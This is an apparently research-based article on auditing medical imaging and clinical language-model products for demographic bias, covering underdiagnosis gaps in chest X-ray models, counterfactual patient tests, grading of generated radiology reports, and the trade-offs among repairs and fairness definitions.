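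In *Foundation Models Fail to Close Fairness Gaps in Medical AI*, Khosravi, Khosravi and colleagues compared foundation models with a conventional network. On 243,331 MIMIC-CXR images, the gap in underdiagnosis between Black and White patients was 7.1 points for the conventional network, 8.5 for RAD-DINO and 6.6 for Google's CXR foundation model. The interval for the conventional network, 5.5 to 8.8, includes both other figures. Gaps between men and women were only 1.5 to 2 points.

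Better labels made more difference than the choice of backbone. When a large language model, instead of the usual rule-based program, extracted the labels from the radiologists' reports, the racial gaps fell to between 5.4 and 6.8 points, and the age gaps shrank by 35% to 46%. The abstract does not specify which labels the researchers used to score the models. If the test labels also changed, part of the original gap may have come from measurement error rather than the models.

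#### Rare findings

In July 2026, Pham and colleagues examined which patients a model misses when the disease is rare. Their model was a conventional network, but the same problem can affect any product that uses a threshold. They tested it on 1,500 images from VinDr-CXR and 78,946 from MIMIC-CXR. They first used thresholds that balanced missed disease against false alarms, then lowered them for rare findings to help the worst-off group, while requiring at least 5% of alerts to be correct in the validation data.

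| Measure | VinDr-CXR, before | VinDr-CXR, after | MIMIC-CXR, before | MIMIC-CXR, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare findings missed, all patients | 47.1% | 26.9% | 86.6% | 74.1% |
| Missed in the worst sex group | 50.7% | 15.7% | 91.2% | 79.5% |
| Missed in the worst age group | 63.3% | 13.3% | 98.3% | 87.3% |
| Missed in the worst racial group | – | – | 94.5% | 88.0% |
| Missed in the worst insurance group | – | – | 90.2% | 81.9% |
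| Alerts for rare findings per 100 images | 4.9 | 38.9 | 6.4 | 19.3 |

The scores did not change, so neither did the AUROC or any other measure of ranking, even though the number of missed patients changed a great deal. The drawback was three to eight times as many alerts, which a busy radiology department might not accept.

After the change, the model missed 26.9% of rare findings overall on VinDr-CXR but only 15.7% in the sex with the higher miss rate, although an overall rate should lie between the rates for men and women. This is probably because about half the images had no recorded sex, so misses in those images counted only in the overall rate. If so, the model missed rare findings most often in patients whose sex was not recorded. The test set also contained only 56 rare findings, so all the VinDr-CXR figures are imprecise.

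#### Disagreements between datasets

Lowering the thresholds helped greatly on VinDr-CXR, but on MIMIC-CXR the model still missed three-quarters of rare findings. Other results even reverse between datasets. Yang and colleagues compared CheXzero with a conventional network of similar accuracy and found that CheXzero had smaller gaps on MIMIC-CXR, but the conventional network generally had smaller gaps on the other four datasets. They note that CheXzero had learned from MIMIC-CXR images and reports, which may have given it an advantage there.

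The two SIIM abstracts also rank the models differently. Google's model had the largest average underdiagnosis gap in one abstract and the smallest racial gap in the other. These results can both be correct because the average included sex and age as well as race.

Even the racial group that fares worst can change between datasets, or between studies of the same dataset. In the study by Lotfinia and colleagues, sensitivity was most often lowest for Hispanic patients in MIMIC-CXR and for Black patients in CheXpert. Yet Bissoto and colleagues, also using CheXpert images, found that their network detected 60% of enlarged hearts in Black patients and 47% in patients overall, with more false alarms in Black patients. Age gaps were more consistent and were large in nearly all of these studies, perhaps partly because researchers often compare the youngest adults with the oldest, whose lungs and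 hearts differ far more than men's and women's do. A manufacturer can therefore expect an age gap almost anywhere, but it cannot use a published audit of another hospital to predict which racial group its own product will serve worst.

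## Auditing models that write reports or give advice

A pneumothorax detector either flags an image or does not, so an auditor can count its false alarms and missed cases. A product that drafts reports has no single threshold for flagging a finding. Its report may describe a small pneumothorax as present, call it possible, put it on the wrong side or leave it out, and each of these affects the patient differently.

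Omissions are easy to overlook because the rest of the report can read well. In *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2025) had three radiologists grade reports that five models and the hospital's own radiologists wrote for 478 emergency patients in Seoul. The graders rated the language of one model, Lingshu, good or excellent 88% of the time, compared with 78% for the hospital's radiologists. But they found an unacceptable, clinically significant miss in 43% of their assessments of Lingshu, compared with 14% for the hospital's radiologists. Lingshu also detected none of the nine pneumothoraces.

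A model can also invent details. When GPT-3.5 wrote reports from patient histories, it added a safari trip in South Africa to those of Black male patients, according to *Unmasking and quantifying racial bias of large language models*. GPT-3.5 is old, but an error table for any model would have no column for invented details like this.

Models' answers also vary between runs. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites a test in which six models changed their decisions in 2.5% to 23.7% of repeated, identical requests. An auditor who runs a man's case and a woman's case only once each can easily mistake this variation for bias.

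Auditors mainly use two tests for models that write reports or give advice. In a counterfactual (or changed-characteristic) test, they change only the patient's characteristics in a written case and compare the model's recommendations. For models that draft reports on images, they grade the drafts for clinically significant errors and compare the results across groups of real patients.

### Changing only the patient's characteristics

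The changed-characteristic test has five steps:

1. Choose the cases, and have clinicians write down the acceptable answers to each.
2. Write versions of each case that differ only in the characteristic under test.
3. Run every version several times through the finished product, starting a new session each time.
4. Reduce each answer to an outcome chosen in advance, such as whether the product recommends a CT scan today.
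5. Compare the versions case by case.

The cases should be unpublished, because a model may have learned the answers to published ones. They should also include borderline decisions. If every doctor would order a CT scan, changing the patient's sex is unlikely to affect the answer, so almost any product will pass a bias test made up of such cases.

When comparing versions of a case, it is safer to contrast "requires an interpreter" with "speaks English" than with no phrase. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) compared cases that gave no social information with the same cases plus one phrase, such as a need for an interpreter. A changed answer could be a reaction to the interpreter or to any added phrase. Saravi, Winkler and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language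 models*, found that even fields reading "Not stated" changed some models' answers, compared with leaving the fields out.

Auditors can indicate a patient's race or sex less directly by using a name instead of a label. They then need several names per group, because a single name may also suggest age or class. Young and Matthews used only two per group.

Refusals should count as an outcome. In the study by Saravi and colleagues, GPT-5.4 declined to make a judgment in 2.7% of its calls. An auditor who discards refusals would not notice if a product declined to help one group more often than another.

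### A paired example

Suppose an auditor writes 200 chest pain cases, each with a male and a female version of the patient, and runs each version through the product once. The product either recommends a CT scan or does not.

| | CT for the woman | No CT for the woman |
|---|---|---|
| CT for the man | 120 | 18 |
| No CT for the man | 6 | 56 |

The product recommends a scan for 138 men (69%) and 126 women (63%), a difference of 6 percentage points. This difference comes entirely from the 24 pairs with different answers. If sex made no difference, those pairs should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6 would occur only about 2% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 1 to 11 points. If the 200 men and 200 women had unrelated cases but the same rates, the interval would be about −3 to 15 points, so pairing makes the test more precise.

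Many audits report the share of pairs with different answers, here 12%, and compare it with the noise floor, which is the share that differ when the same input is run twice. Young and Matthews write that a rate below the floor cannot be attributed to the patient's characteristics. Measuring the floor is good practice, but this rule can hide real bias. Suppose a product recommends a scan in 50% of runs for a man and 30% of runs for an otherwise identical woman. The answers for the man and the woman will differ in 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 50% of pairs. Two runs for the same man will also differ in 50% of pairs, so the comparison misses the 20-point gap.

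The main result should be the difference in recommendation rates, because random changes tend to cancel out over many cases and a bias does not. With five runs per version, the auditor averages the runs for each case and resamples cases to compute the confidence interval, as an image audit resamples patients.

### What changed-characteristic tests have found

In the largest such study, published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025, Omar, Soffer and colleagues gave nine language models 1,000 emergency department cases, each in 32 versions with different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million answers. Mount Sinai, the researchers' institution, announced in *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) that the models sometimes changed the patient's priority, tests, treatment or mental health evaluation even though the clinical details were identical.

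According to UCSF's *Editor's Pick*, the models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended CT or MRI scans more often for patients labelled as high-income. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that these patterns appeared in all nine models, held after correction for multiple comparisons and had no basis in clinical guidelines. It also reports that the models recommended mental health assessment for LGBTQIA+ subgroups six to seven times as often as for "other groups", a phrase that leaves the exact comparison unclear.

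With 1.7 million answers, a statistically significant difference may be trivial, though a sixfold difference would be serious. But the nine models included GPT-4o, and developers have since replaced that generation. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, which found differences in emergency priority by race and sex, also tested models of about the same age, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1.

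Three studies from 2026, including those by Saravi and colleagues and by Young and Matthews, tested newer models. The third, *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* (Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues, 2026), used diagnostic quiz cases from the journal *Radiology*.

| Study | Models | Cases | Result for race and sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horiuchi and colleagues | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 286 published radiology cases | 14 of 288 comparisons significant, without correction |
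| Saravi and colleagues | GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 705 dental radiographs | Significant shifts, all below 6% of one category on the rating scales |
| Young and Matthews | 17 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56 written pain cases | None of 1,386 comparisons significant after correction |

Horiuchi and colleagues concluded that the models were biased, especially against Black patients, and that asking a model to reason step by step might help. Their results hardly support this. They found 14 significant results in 288 comparisons, about as many as chance alone would produce at the 5% level.

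The shifts in the dental study are more convincing but small. GPT-5.4 recommended treatment that was 0.052 of a step more invasive, on a five-step scale, for patients labelled Hispanic. This is equivalent to moving about 5 patients in 100 up one step, for example from a filling to a root canal. The choice of model mattered far more, as the three models' diagnoses of the same radiographs agreed little better than chance.

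Young and Matthews showed that any difference between groups in pain ratings was smaller than one point on a scale from 0 to 10, which is stronger evidence than failing to find a difference. An auditor who wants to claim that a product treats groups equally needs this kind of evidence, with the largest acceptable difference fixed in advance. They could not draw as strong a conclusion about opioid decisions, because their smaller study, of four models, could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points.

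Stated race and sex therefore seem to affect newer models less than the 2025 results might suggest, at least in short written cases. The same models could still be biased by income, housing or sexuality, which these three studies did not test. An audit that varies only race and sex could miss the patients most at risk. Young and Matthews cite a triage study in which mentioning homelessness, substance use or psychiatric history led to harmful changes in priority, but mentioning race, language or insurance did not.

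A product can also pass this test by giving everyone the same bad advice. TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy* describes how Mount Sinai researchers tested ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, on 960 scenarios, which they made by varying race, gender and other details in 60 cases. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) reports that the product may fail to send users to emergency care in a significant number of serious cases. To detect such failures, the auditor needs the clinicians' list of acceptable answers.

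### When a different recommendation is justified

Some recommendations should depend on the patient's characteristics. A 30-year-old woman with abdominal pain may need a pregnancy test before a CT scan, while a man does not. A product that recommended the scan for both without mentioning a pregnancy test would be unsafe for the woman, but it would appear unbiased in a changed-characteristic test.

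Horiuchi and colleagues excluded 44 cases of diseases that mostly affect one sex, but acknowledged that some remaining differences might reflect real differences in how common a disease is. Before the test, clinicians who have not seen the product's answers should record for each case whether the characteristic ought to change the recommendation, how, and on what evidence. The auditor can then count as errors both differences that should not exist and necessary differences that are missing.

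Social circumstances are harder to judge. A doctor may reasonably keep a homeless patient in hospital longer because the patient has nowhere to recover. Income may affect which treatment a patient can afford, but it does not change whether they need a scan. The clinicians should therefore judge medical need separately from the practical plan. More care is not always better, since an unnecessary invasive procedure or psychiatric referral can do harm.

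### Whether written cases predict real care

Changing only the label for a patient's background isolates its effect, because nothing else in the text can explain a consistent change in the answer. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* partly tested whether such changes also occur with real records by changing the labels in de-identified case reports from a Boston hospital, and GPT-4o's recommendations still shifted. But the paper warns against treating its results as direct predictors of errors in patient care.

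The warning is justified because real patients differ in more than a label. A doctor may have written a shorter history for a patient who spoke little English, or used disparaging language about one with an addiction. A model that ignored the label "Hispanic" could still give Hispanic patients worse advice if their notes contained less information. A test can also overstate bias if the model reacts to an explicit label that never appears in the hospital's notes.

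Saravi and colleagues attached text giving ten combinations of race and sex to the same radiograph, but a radiograph contains traces of the real patient's sex and race, as Gichoya and colleagues showed. Changing the text tests how the model reacts to the text, but cannot show whether it reads women's images as well as men's.

A changed-characteristic test can therefore reveal a fault but cannot rule one out. The auditor should also run the product on real, unaltered cases from each group and compare its answers with the clinicians'. If the product does worse on one group's real cases but its answers don't change when the label does, the cause probably lies in the notes, the images or the illnesses.

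### Language, dialect and literacy

The way a patient writes or speaks can also change a model's answer. Young and Matthews cite research outside medicine in which language models made racist decisions based on dialect alone, but nearly all the medical audits they reviewed stated race or sex explicitly. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* describes a set of 415 test items that includes changes in both wording and patient identity.

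To test how a model handles a dialect, the auditor can ask people who speak it to rewrite the patients' messages in their own words. A clinician who knows the dialect then checks that the symptoms, their severity and their timing are unchanged. For a product that accepts speech, the auditor should record real speakers so the test also covers transcription errors.

Translations need a similar check by someone fluent in both languages, and the auditor should score the answers in each language against the same list of acceptable answers. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* found similar patterns of bias with Chinese and English prompts, but this does not establish that the advice was equally good in both languages.

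To test for literacy bias, an auditor needs two versions of each patient message. One gives all the facts in plain, misspelled sentences, and the answer should stay the same. The other leaves out an important fact, as a real patient might, and the auditor checks whether the product asks for it. Adding the patient's level of education to the case is a poor substitute. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models this way and found fewer differences by education than by sex, ethnicity, income or insurance, but stating a patient's education does not test how a model handles a confusing message.

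An audit should also check the language the product uses. Horiuchi and colleagues cite a study in which models simplified radiology reports to a lower reading level for Black patients than for others. Race is no reason to give a patient a simpler summary, though one may help a patient who wants it. Simplifying can also remove a warning, so the auditor should measure each summary's reading level and count the essential facts it contains.

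### Comparing drafted reports between groups

For software that drafts radiology reports, the auditor starts with the same kind of test set and reference standard as for a detector. The software drafts a report on each image with the settings the hospital will use. Radiologists who do not know the patient's recorded group then list every missed finding, false finding, wrong location and invented statement, and decide whether each could affect care. They also list partial omissions, such as those the radiologists in *TransXplainRRG* (2026) found in drafts that named some of a patient's tubes and lines but left out others.

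The main result is the share of each group's reports that contain at least one clinically significant error. The graders should also count omissions and false statements separately. They should score the hospital's original reports the same way, mixed in with the drafts. If women's images are harder to interpret, the radiologists' reports on them will probably contain more errors too.

The results from Seoul show why this comparison helps. A "significant miss" below is any clinically significant miss, including those the graders found understandable. "Invented information" is any statement that nobody could derive from one frontal radiograph, such as a comparison with an earlier image.

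| Source of report | Significant miss, men | Significant miss, women | Invented information, men | Invented information, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 27.8% | 34.0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| AIRead | 18.8% | 22.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| MedGemma | 27.5% | 28.4% | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| MAIRA-2 | 34.5% | 40.1% | 19.3% | 14.7% |
| MedVersa | 35.2% | 43.0% | 11.5% | 13.5% |
| Lingshu | 55.6% | 59.4% | 6.9% | 17.1% |

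MedVersa's rate of significant misses was about 8 percentage points higher for women than for men, and the radiologists' rate was about 6 points higher. Much of the model's gap may therefore come from differences between the patients, but the audit report should still give the full gap.

Lingshu invented information more than twice as often for women as for men. Lim and colleagues did not test this difference and wrote only that general trends were similar in both sexes. Even if the three graders' ratings of each patient count as one observation, the 95% interval for the gap is about 4 to 16 percentage points. Age explains little of the gap, since the rates were 12.5% in patients aged 65 and over and 9.2% in younger ones. But the gap between the sexes is the most striking of many possible comparisons, so it needs confirmation in new patients. The study's favourable results for AIRead also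 need independent confirmation, because both senior authors have ties to the company that makes it.

Other studies have used automatic scores instead of radiologists to compare groups. *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning* (2026) found no significant difference by sex, age or race and took this as "indicating equitable performance", which is too strong a conclusion. Reports on non-White women scored 0.92 on average, nearly a fifth lower than the 1.13 for White women, and a larger sample might well have shown that this gap was real. *FairLLaVA* (2026) compared several models on two datasets and found that groups with more training cases did not receive better reports.

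Serious errors are fairly rare in good drafts, so these comparisons need large samples. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), 4.6% of a model's drafts and 3.0% of the original reports contained a critical error. Detecting an error rate twice as high as 4.6% in one group would take about 470 graded reports per group, by the usual sample-size formula. Grading that many for several groups takes radiologists weeks, which is the main reason manufacturers want software to do it.

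Some newer products are agents, which call separate tools to detect or measure findings before a language model writes the answer. *DUCX* (2026) divides the gaps between groups in these systems into those that come from the choice of tools, the order in which the agent uses them and the language model's reasoning. An auditor needs a log of every tool call to separate these sources.

### Checking the grader

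Radiologists often disagree about how serious an error is. In *TransXplainRRG*, radiologists agreed only moderately on the risk category of generated reports, with a weighted kappa of 0.45, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The auditor should write the grading rules in advance, have the graders practise on reports that are not in the test, and use several graders per report, as is done for the reference standard.

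Automatic scores are cheaper, but some are poor measures of how many errors a report contains. *RadEval* (2025) compared them with radiologists' counts of significant errors. BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how many words a draft shares with the original report, had no significant relationship with the total number of errors. A score based on the labelling program CheXbert tended to be higher for reports with more errors. GREEN, which uses a language model to identify errors, was the most reliable. *CRIMSON* (2026) found that weighting errors by severity brought a language model's grades closer to the judgment of six radiologists, though on only 50 cases.

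Language-model graders have systematic faults of their own. According to *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026), they readily detect real errors but penalise harmless differences in wording. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) found that most graders overestimated the number of errors in reports with fewer than six and underestimated it in reports with more. This would make a gap between a well-served group and a badly served one look smaller than it is. The graders also undercounted missing findings when a report had more than one.

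Undercounting omissions can even reverse an audit's result. Suppose 10% of men's reports and 13% of women's contain a significant error, and the women's errors are more often omissions. If the grader detects 90% of the faulty reports for men but only 65% of those for women, the measured error rates would be 9.0% for men and about 8.5% for women, making the product appear slightly better for women.

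The auditor therefore has to check the grader against radiologists separately in each group. Innolitics suggests that experts could label 1,000 reports out of 10,000 and leave the rest to a language model. If the 1,000 are a random sample, a group that makes up 8% of patients contributes 80 reports, and at an error rate of 4.6% only about four of them contain a critical error. That is too few to tell whether the grader works for that group. The auditor should add more reports from small groups and plant known errors, including omissions, in some correct reports.

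The grader should receive the draft and the reference findings without the patient's race, sex or name, unless these affect the diagnosis. It should also run on a different foundation model from the product, because two copies of one model may miss the same errors. If the check shows that the grader's accuracy differs between groups, the auditor should base the comparison on the radiologists' grades alone.

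## Explaining a gap and deciding whether the product may be used

An auditor who finds that a product misses disease 8 percentage points more often in one group than in another must still find the cause, because the fix depends on it. Correcting the labels will not help if the gap comes from an old X-ray machine, and changing the threshold will not help if the backbone cannot detect the disease. Somebody must then decide whether the product, repaired or not, is good enough to use. A dispute in *Nature Medicine* shows how hard it is to find the cause.

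### The dispute over underdiagnosis

For *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021), Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues trained conventional networks on three public collections totaling 707,626 images, separately and combined. They used one threshold for every patient and compared underdiagnosis rates. In MIMIC-CXR, the rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid. In ChestX-ray14, it was higher for men and patients over 80, but that collection comes from a research hospital that admits only people with illnesses under study.

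The groups with the most missed disease generally had the fewest false alarms. Random noise would have raised both kinds of error, so Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues concluded that the networks were selectively misclassifying these patients as healthy. They suspected the networks were amplifying a bias of the doctors whose reports supplied the labels.

In *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) objected that differences between the patients could produce the same pattern. Depending on race, 7% to 9% of women over 40 in CheXpert have the label "no finding", compared with 14% to 21% of younger women. A network that uses age as a shortcut will therefore miss more disease and raise fewer false alarms in younger women.

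They also objected to the labels. The researchers had split each collection at random into training and test images, so any mistake that doctors made more often in one group would appear in both parts. Suppose 100 of 1,000 women have a pneumothorax, and the original radiologists overlooked 20 of them. The labels then count 80 women as sick and 920 as healthy. One network flags 90% of all 100 sick women. Another has learned the radiologists' bias and flags 90% of the 80 women labelled sick but none of the 20 who were overlooked. Both wrongly flag 10% of the 900 women who are actually healthy.

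| | True miss rate | Miss rate against the labels | False alarms against the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair network | 10% | 10% | 11.7% |
| Network that copied the bias | 28% | 10% | 9.8% |

If the true rates for men are both 10%, the biased network appears to treat men and women almost equally, while the fair one seems to raise too many alarms in women.

However, a fair network tested on such labels would produce extra false alarms in the underdiagnosed group, and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found fewer in that group. Doctors' omissions in the test labels are therefore a poor explanation of their result. Differences in age and disease are still good explanations, and so is real bias in the networks.

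Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022) raised the related problem of confounding in *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, and *Nature Medicine* published a reply to both letters. The original paper had already addressed prevalence, arguing that a group that a product underdiagnoses is at a disadvantage even if this happens because fewer of its members are ill. This is true, and Bernhardt and colleagues never claimed that the networks were fair. The two sides disagree mostly about whether unequal miss rates show that a model is biased.

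#### Testing the objection

Glocker and colleagues, including all three people who wrote the first letter, later tested the objection on similar networks. They resampled the test images so that the racial groups had similar ages and disease rates, then measured the errors again.

| Error | Black patients, before | Black patients, after | White patients, before | White patients, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
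| Wrongly labelled "no finding", CheXpert | 23% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Wrongly labelled "no finding", MIMIC-CXR | 25% | 21% | 19% | 20% |
| Pleural effusion missed, CheXpert | 29% | 28% | 23% | 22% |
| Pleural effusion missed, MIMIC-CXR | 21% | 20% | 16% | 15% |

The racial gap on "no finding" mostly disappeared, so it came largely from differences between the patients. Part of the reason may be that sick Black patients more often had diseases that are harder for networks to detect. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reported that the patients their networks wrongly classified as healthy had disproportionately few effusions and disproportionately many lung lesions. In MIMIC-CXR, 27% of images of White patients show an effusion, compared with 16% of images of Black patients.

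The gap on effusion barely changed, and nobody has explained it. Glocker and colleagues also tested each network on the other hospital's images and found similar gaps. They took this as a sign that the test sets, rather than the models, were responsible. That inference is weaker, because programs extracted the labels in both collections from American radiologists' reports. If the reports at both hospitals had the same fault, both networks could have learned it.

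### Separating the causes

*No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) explains why images and labels alone cannot show whether a difference between groups is harmless or unjust. Groups may differ in how common a disease is, in how it looks, or in how people label it, and in each case either kind of difference can produce the same data. An auditor therefore has to know how the hospital selected, imaged and diagnosed its patients.

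For the pneumothorax product, the following checks cover the likeliest causes:

| Possible cause | Check | Repair to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Too few training images | Retrain the adapter with half the group's images and see whether the gap grows | More images from the group |
| More wrong labels in one group | Have radiologists re-read a random sample from each group without seeing the labels | Corrected labels |
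| Milder or more severe disease | Compare groups within each size of pneumothorax | More images of the sizes the product misses |
| Different prevalence in training | See whether the gap disappears with a separate threshold for each group | Reweighted training data or a new threshold |
| Different imaging practice | Compare groups within each machine and view | More images from the weaker machine |

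The cause researchers mention most often is **too few images**. In a 2026 review, *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, unrepresentative data made up 38% of the reported instances of bias and faulty labels 19%, though these figures do not measure how much each cause contributes. More images do not always help. Glocker and colleagues trained one network on CheXpert, with 5,596 images of Black patients, and another on MIMIC-CXR, with 19,934. On the CheXpert test images, the share of effusions missed was 6 percentage points higher in Black patients than in White patients for the CheXpert network, and 5 points higher for the MIMIC-CXR network.

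**Wrong labels.** *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) describes an experiment on the effect of label errors. For eleven combinations of a dataset and a patient characteristic, the researchers relabelled 25% of the diseased patients in one group as healthy, trained networks on the altered data and tested them on correct labels. The false labels did no significant harm where a network could not easily recognise the group from the image (an AUROC below 0.9), because the network learned mostly from the other group's correct labels. As groups became easier to recognise, accuracy fell more in the mislabelled group. Networks could recognise sex, age and race in chest radiographs with an AUROC above 0.9, so a manufacturer of chest software has particular reason to check its labels.

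Agreement between radiologists is not enough to rule out label errors as a cause of bias. In *From Detection to Mitigation*, Mottez, Fay and colleagues (2025) found that radiologists departed from the majority opinion about equally often for men (9.3%) and women (9.6%), and concluded that label noise was probably not a major cause of bias. But radiologists can agree and still be wrong, for example when they all miss the same small pneumothorax. The comparison also left out Black patients, and the training labels came from reports.

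**Severity.** *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) gives the example of a group that is diagnosed later, so the same disease looks worse on their radiographs. Those images include few early cases from that group, so a product trained on them may miss such cases. Jones and colleagues doubt that anything but better data will generally fix this. But some differences in appearance are biological, such as the effect of breast density on how cancer looks in men and women, and a model should learn them.

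One suggested way to tell whether a difference between groups comes from bias is to imagine a hospital without the bias and ask whether the difference would still be there. Older people would still have more Alzheimer's disease, so a model should use age to predict it. A racial difference in skin cancer that arose because some patients could not get to a dermatologist should disappear, so a model should not rely on it.

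**Imaging practice.** *CLARiTy* (2025) describes a chest radiograph model with an AUROC of 0.803 on images taken from back to front, usually of patients who can stand, and 0.786 on images taken from front to back, as bedside images usually are. The model would therefore perform worse for a group with more bedside images, whatever the group's sex or race. The AUROC for all images together was 0.808, higher than for either view, probably because patients too ill to stand have more disease, so a model can raise its overall score by recognising the view.

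### Repairs and what they cost

Bernhardt and colleagues consider new labels the most effective remedy for systematic mislabelling, and perhaps the only one. A manufacturer can feasibly relabel its own training data. If a reading takes two minutes, two radiologists who each read the same 4,000 images need about 270 hours in total. But the manufacturer cannot relabel the hundreds of thousands of images used to pretrain its backbone.

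Retraining the adapter is cheap as well. Mottez and colleagues froze a conventional network and replaced its last layer with a set of decision trees, which meant fitting about 20,000 parameters instead of 8 million. Gaps shrank further when they also let the model pick extra training images about which it was uncertain. They give miss rates for effusion in women:

| | White women | Asian women | Black women | Largest gap |
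|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 15.9% | 13.6% | 15.4% | 2.3 points |
| After | 14.9% | 13.9% | 14.3% | 1.0 point |

The gap narrowed partly because performance for Asian women got slightly worse. The changes are also small enough to be due to chance, and the paper gives no confidence intervals for them. The rates don't fit the paper's statement that the thresholds kept sensitivity above 95%, which would mean missing fewer than 5% of effusions.

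A more powerful adapter does not reliably narrow gaps between groups. On a frozen RAD-DINO backbone, Gupta and colleagues raised the AUROC for pneumothorax from 0.886 to 0.940 by replacing a linear adapter with one of 38 million parameters, but differences between groups shrank for some findings and grew for others.

If the backbone produces the same features for a small pneumothorax in a woman as for a healthy lung, the manufacturer has to unfreeze and retrain it or buy another backbone. Retraining requires more computation and images, and it risks catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses general abilities while learning a new task. With only a few thousand images, the retrained model could easily be worse than the original.

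Another approach is to remove information about the group from the features, as concept erasure does. Jones and Glocker report a proof that, in an idealised setting, this cannot improve predictions for patients who resemble those in the training data, because the model either was not using the information or loses something that helped it. Removal can help only if the link between group and disease is weaker or absent where the hospital will use the product.

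#### Separate thresholds

When two groups' scores differ only by a shift, a separate threshold for one group works well. In the earlier example of two groups with equal AUROCs, lowering group B's threshold by half a standard deviation cuts its miss rate from 31% to 16%. Both groups then have the same miss rate and false-positive rate.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues list several drawbacks of using separate thresholds for different groups. The product must have data on each patient's group. Small groups have too few patients to set a threshold accurately, and the number of thresholds multiplies with every characteristic. People also describe their own race differently at different times. If the AUROCs differ between groups, separate thresholds may be unable to equalise both kinds of error unless the product is designed to make random mistakes in the better-served group.

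Setting a separate threshold for each age band avoids most of these difficulties, since age is usually in the image file. Separate thresholds by race are much harder to defend. In the United States, they would also make race an input to the product, and hospitals must look for inputs of that kind under Section 1557. The manufacturer could instead lower the threshold for everyone and accept more false alarms.

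#### A narrower intended use

If no repair works, the manufacturer can exclude the patients or images for which the product works poorly. This is reasonable for children, or for images from an old portable machine, because staff can recognise both before they run the software. The exclusion doesn't protect these patients if the hospital still runs the product on every image. Excluding women from a product for emergency departments would be unreasonable, so the manufacturer should delay the sale instead.

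After any repair, the auditor needs test patients who played no part in choosing it, for the same reason as with the threshold.

### Does fairness carry over to another hospital?

The most extensive evidence on this comes from a 2024 study by Yang and colleagues, who trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR to predict four findings. They used six training methods, some designed to reduce gaps between groups. Those methods reduced these gaps in other patients from the same hospital. For example, standard networks' miss rates for enlarged hearts differed by about 20 percentage points between the youngest and oldest adults, and the better methods closed this gap with a similar AUROC. For "no finding", though, the networks with smaller error gaps had larger differences in calibration between groups.

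They then tested the networks on five other collections. Accurate networks generally stayed accurate, but those with small gaps between groups in Boston did not reliably have small gaps elsewhere. In five of the 16 combinations of finding and patient characteristic they compared, networks with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger ones elsewhere, and in three more the relationship was positive but weak. The correlation between the gaps in Boston and elsewhere was −0.50 for pneumothorax across groups defined by sex and race, and 0.98 for effusion across age groups.

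One network trained on CheXpert wrongly labelled sick women and sick men as healthy at almost the same rate when tested on CheXpert (a gap of −0.1 points). On MIMIC-CXR, the rate rose for both sexes, by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a significant gap of 3.2 points.

These figures probably reflect both real changes in performance and differences in how each collection was labelled. Even so, a manufacturer cannot assume that a gap it closed at one hospital will stay closed at another.

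Networks that encoded less about patients were often the fairest at new hospitals. Among networks with nearly the best AUROC, those with the weakest encoding had smaller gaps at other hospitals, on average, than those with the smallest gaps at the original hospital. The reported p-value of about 10⁻⁹⁴ is implausibly small for a comparison across 42 settings, probably for the same reason as in the CheXzero study. A developer with data from only one hospital could use the strength of encoding to help choose a model, but this cannot replace a test at the new hospital.

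### Equal error rates or equal predictive values

Some gaps will remain in any product, because several reasonable definitions of fairness conflict. If a product has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% in both group A and group B, but pneumothorax is four times as common in group A, a positive result is more likely to be correct for a patient in group A.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
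| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| With pneumothorax | 200 | 50 |
| Correctly flagged | 160 | 40 |
| Wrongly flagged | 80 | 95 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 67% | 30% |
| Share of unflagged patients who are ill | 5.3% | 1.2% |

The error rates are equal, yet an alert means something quite different in each group. The share of alerts that are correct is the positive predictive value, *v*. With sensitivity *s*, false-positive rate *f* and prevalence *π*,

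*v* / (1 − *v*) = (*s* / *f*) × *π* / (1 − *π*).

If a product has the same sensitivity (*s*) and false-positive rate (*f*) in both groups but the prevalence of the condition (*π*) differs, its positive predictive value (*v*) must differ too. The only useful exception is a product that never raises a false alarm.

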